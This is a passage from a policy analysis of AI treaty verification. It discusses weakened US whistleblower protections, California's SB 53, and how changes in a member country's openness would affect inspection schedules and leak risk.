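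Protection for whistleblowers inside the US government has also weakened. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who led the Office of Special Counsel, the independent agency that protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. Dellinger sued but dropped the case after an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect. In February 2026 the administration issued a rule creating a new category for an estimated 50,000 officials who influence policy. These officials are easier to dismiss and can't take complaints of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, so they have to rely on the agencies that employ them for protection.

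During the same period, California's SB 53 made it safer for researchers at large AI companies there to report dangers. It took effect in January 2026, when a federal official who supervised AI policy might have had less protection than before. A single national score would hide this difference. If a treaty required countries to protect particular people, the difference would be easier to see, because a verifier could check whether the relevant laws and offices still existed.

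A decline in a country's openness would cause different problems depending on the role openness played. If it were a condition of entry, the other members would have to choose between expelling the country and ignoring their own rule, and they would find it very hard to expel the United States. If open countries received fewer inspections, a country that became less open could be inspected too little without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, if the chance of a leak in the open state fell from 60 to 30 per cent and inspectors still made only 8 visits, the remaining risk would rise from 1.9 to about 3.2 per cent.

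Members could review each country's protections every year and increase inspections when those protections weakened. However, a government that planned to cheat would have a reason to silence its insiders first, and could do so faster than the other members could respond. It can dismiss an official in a day, while an inspectorate may need months to train more inspectors and years to develop new monitoring equipment. A treaty that gives open states fewer inspections would therefore need spare inspectors and equipment ready before any of those states became less open.
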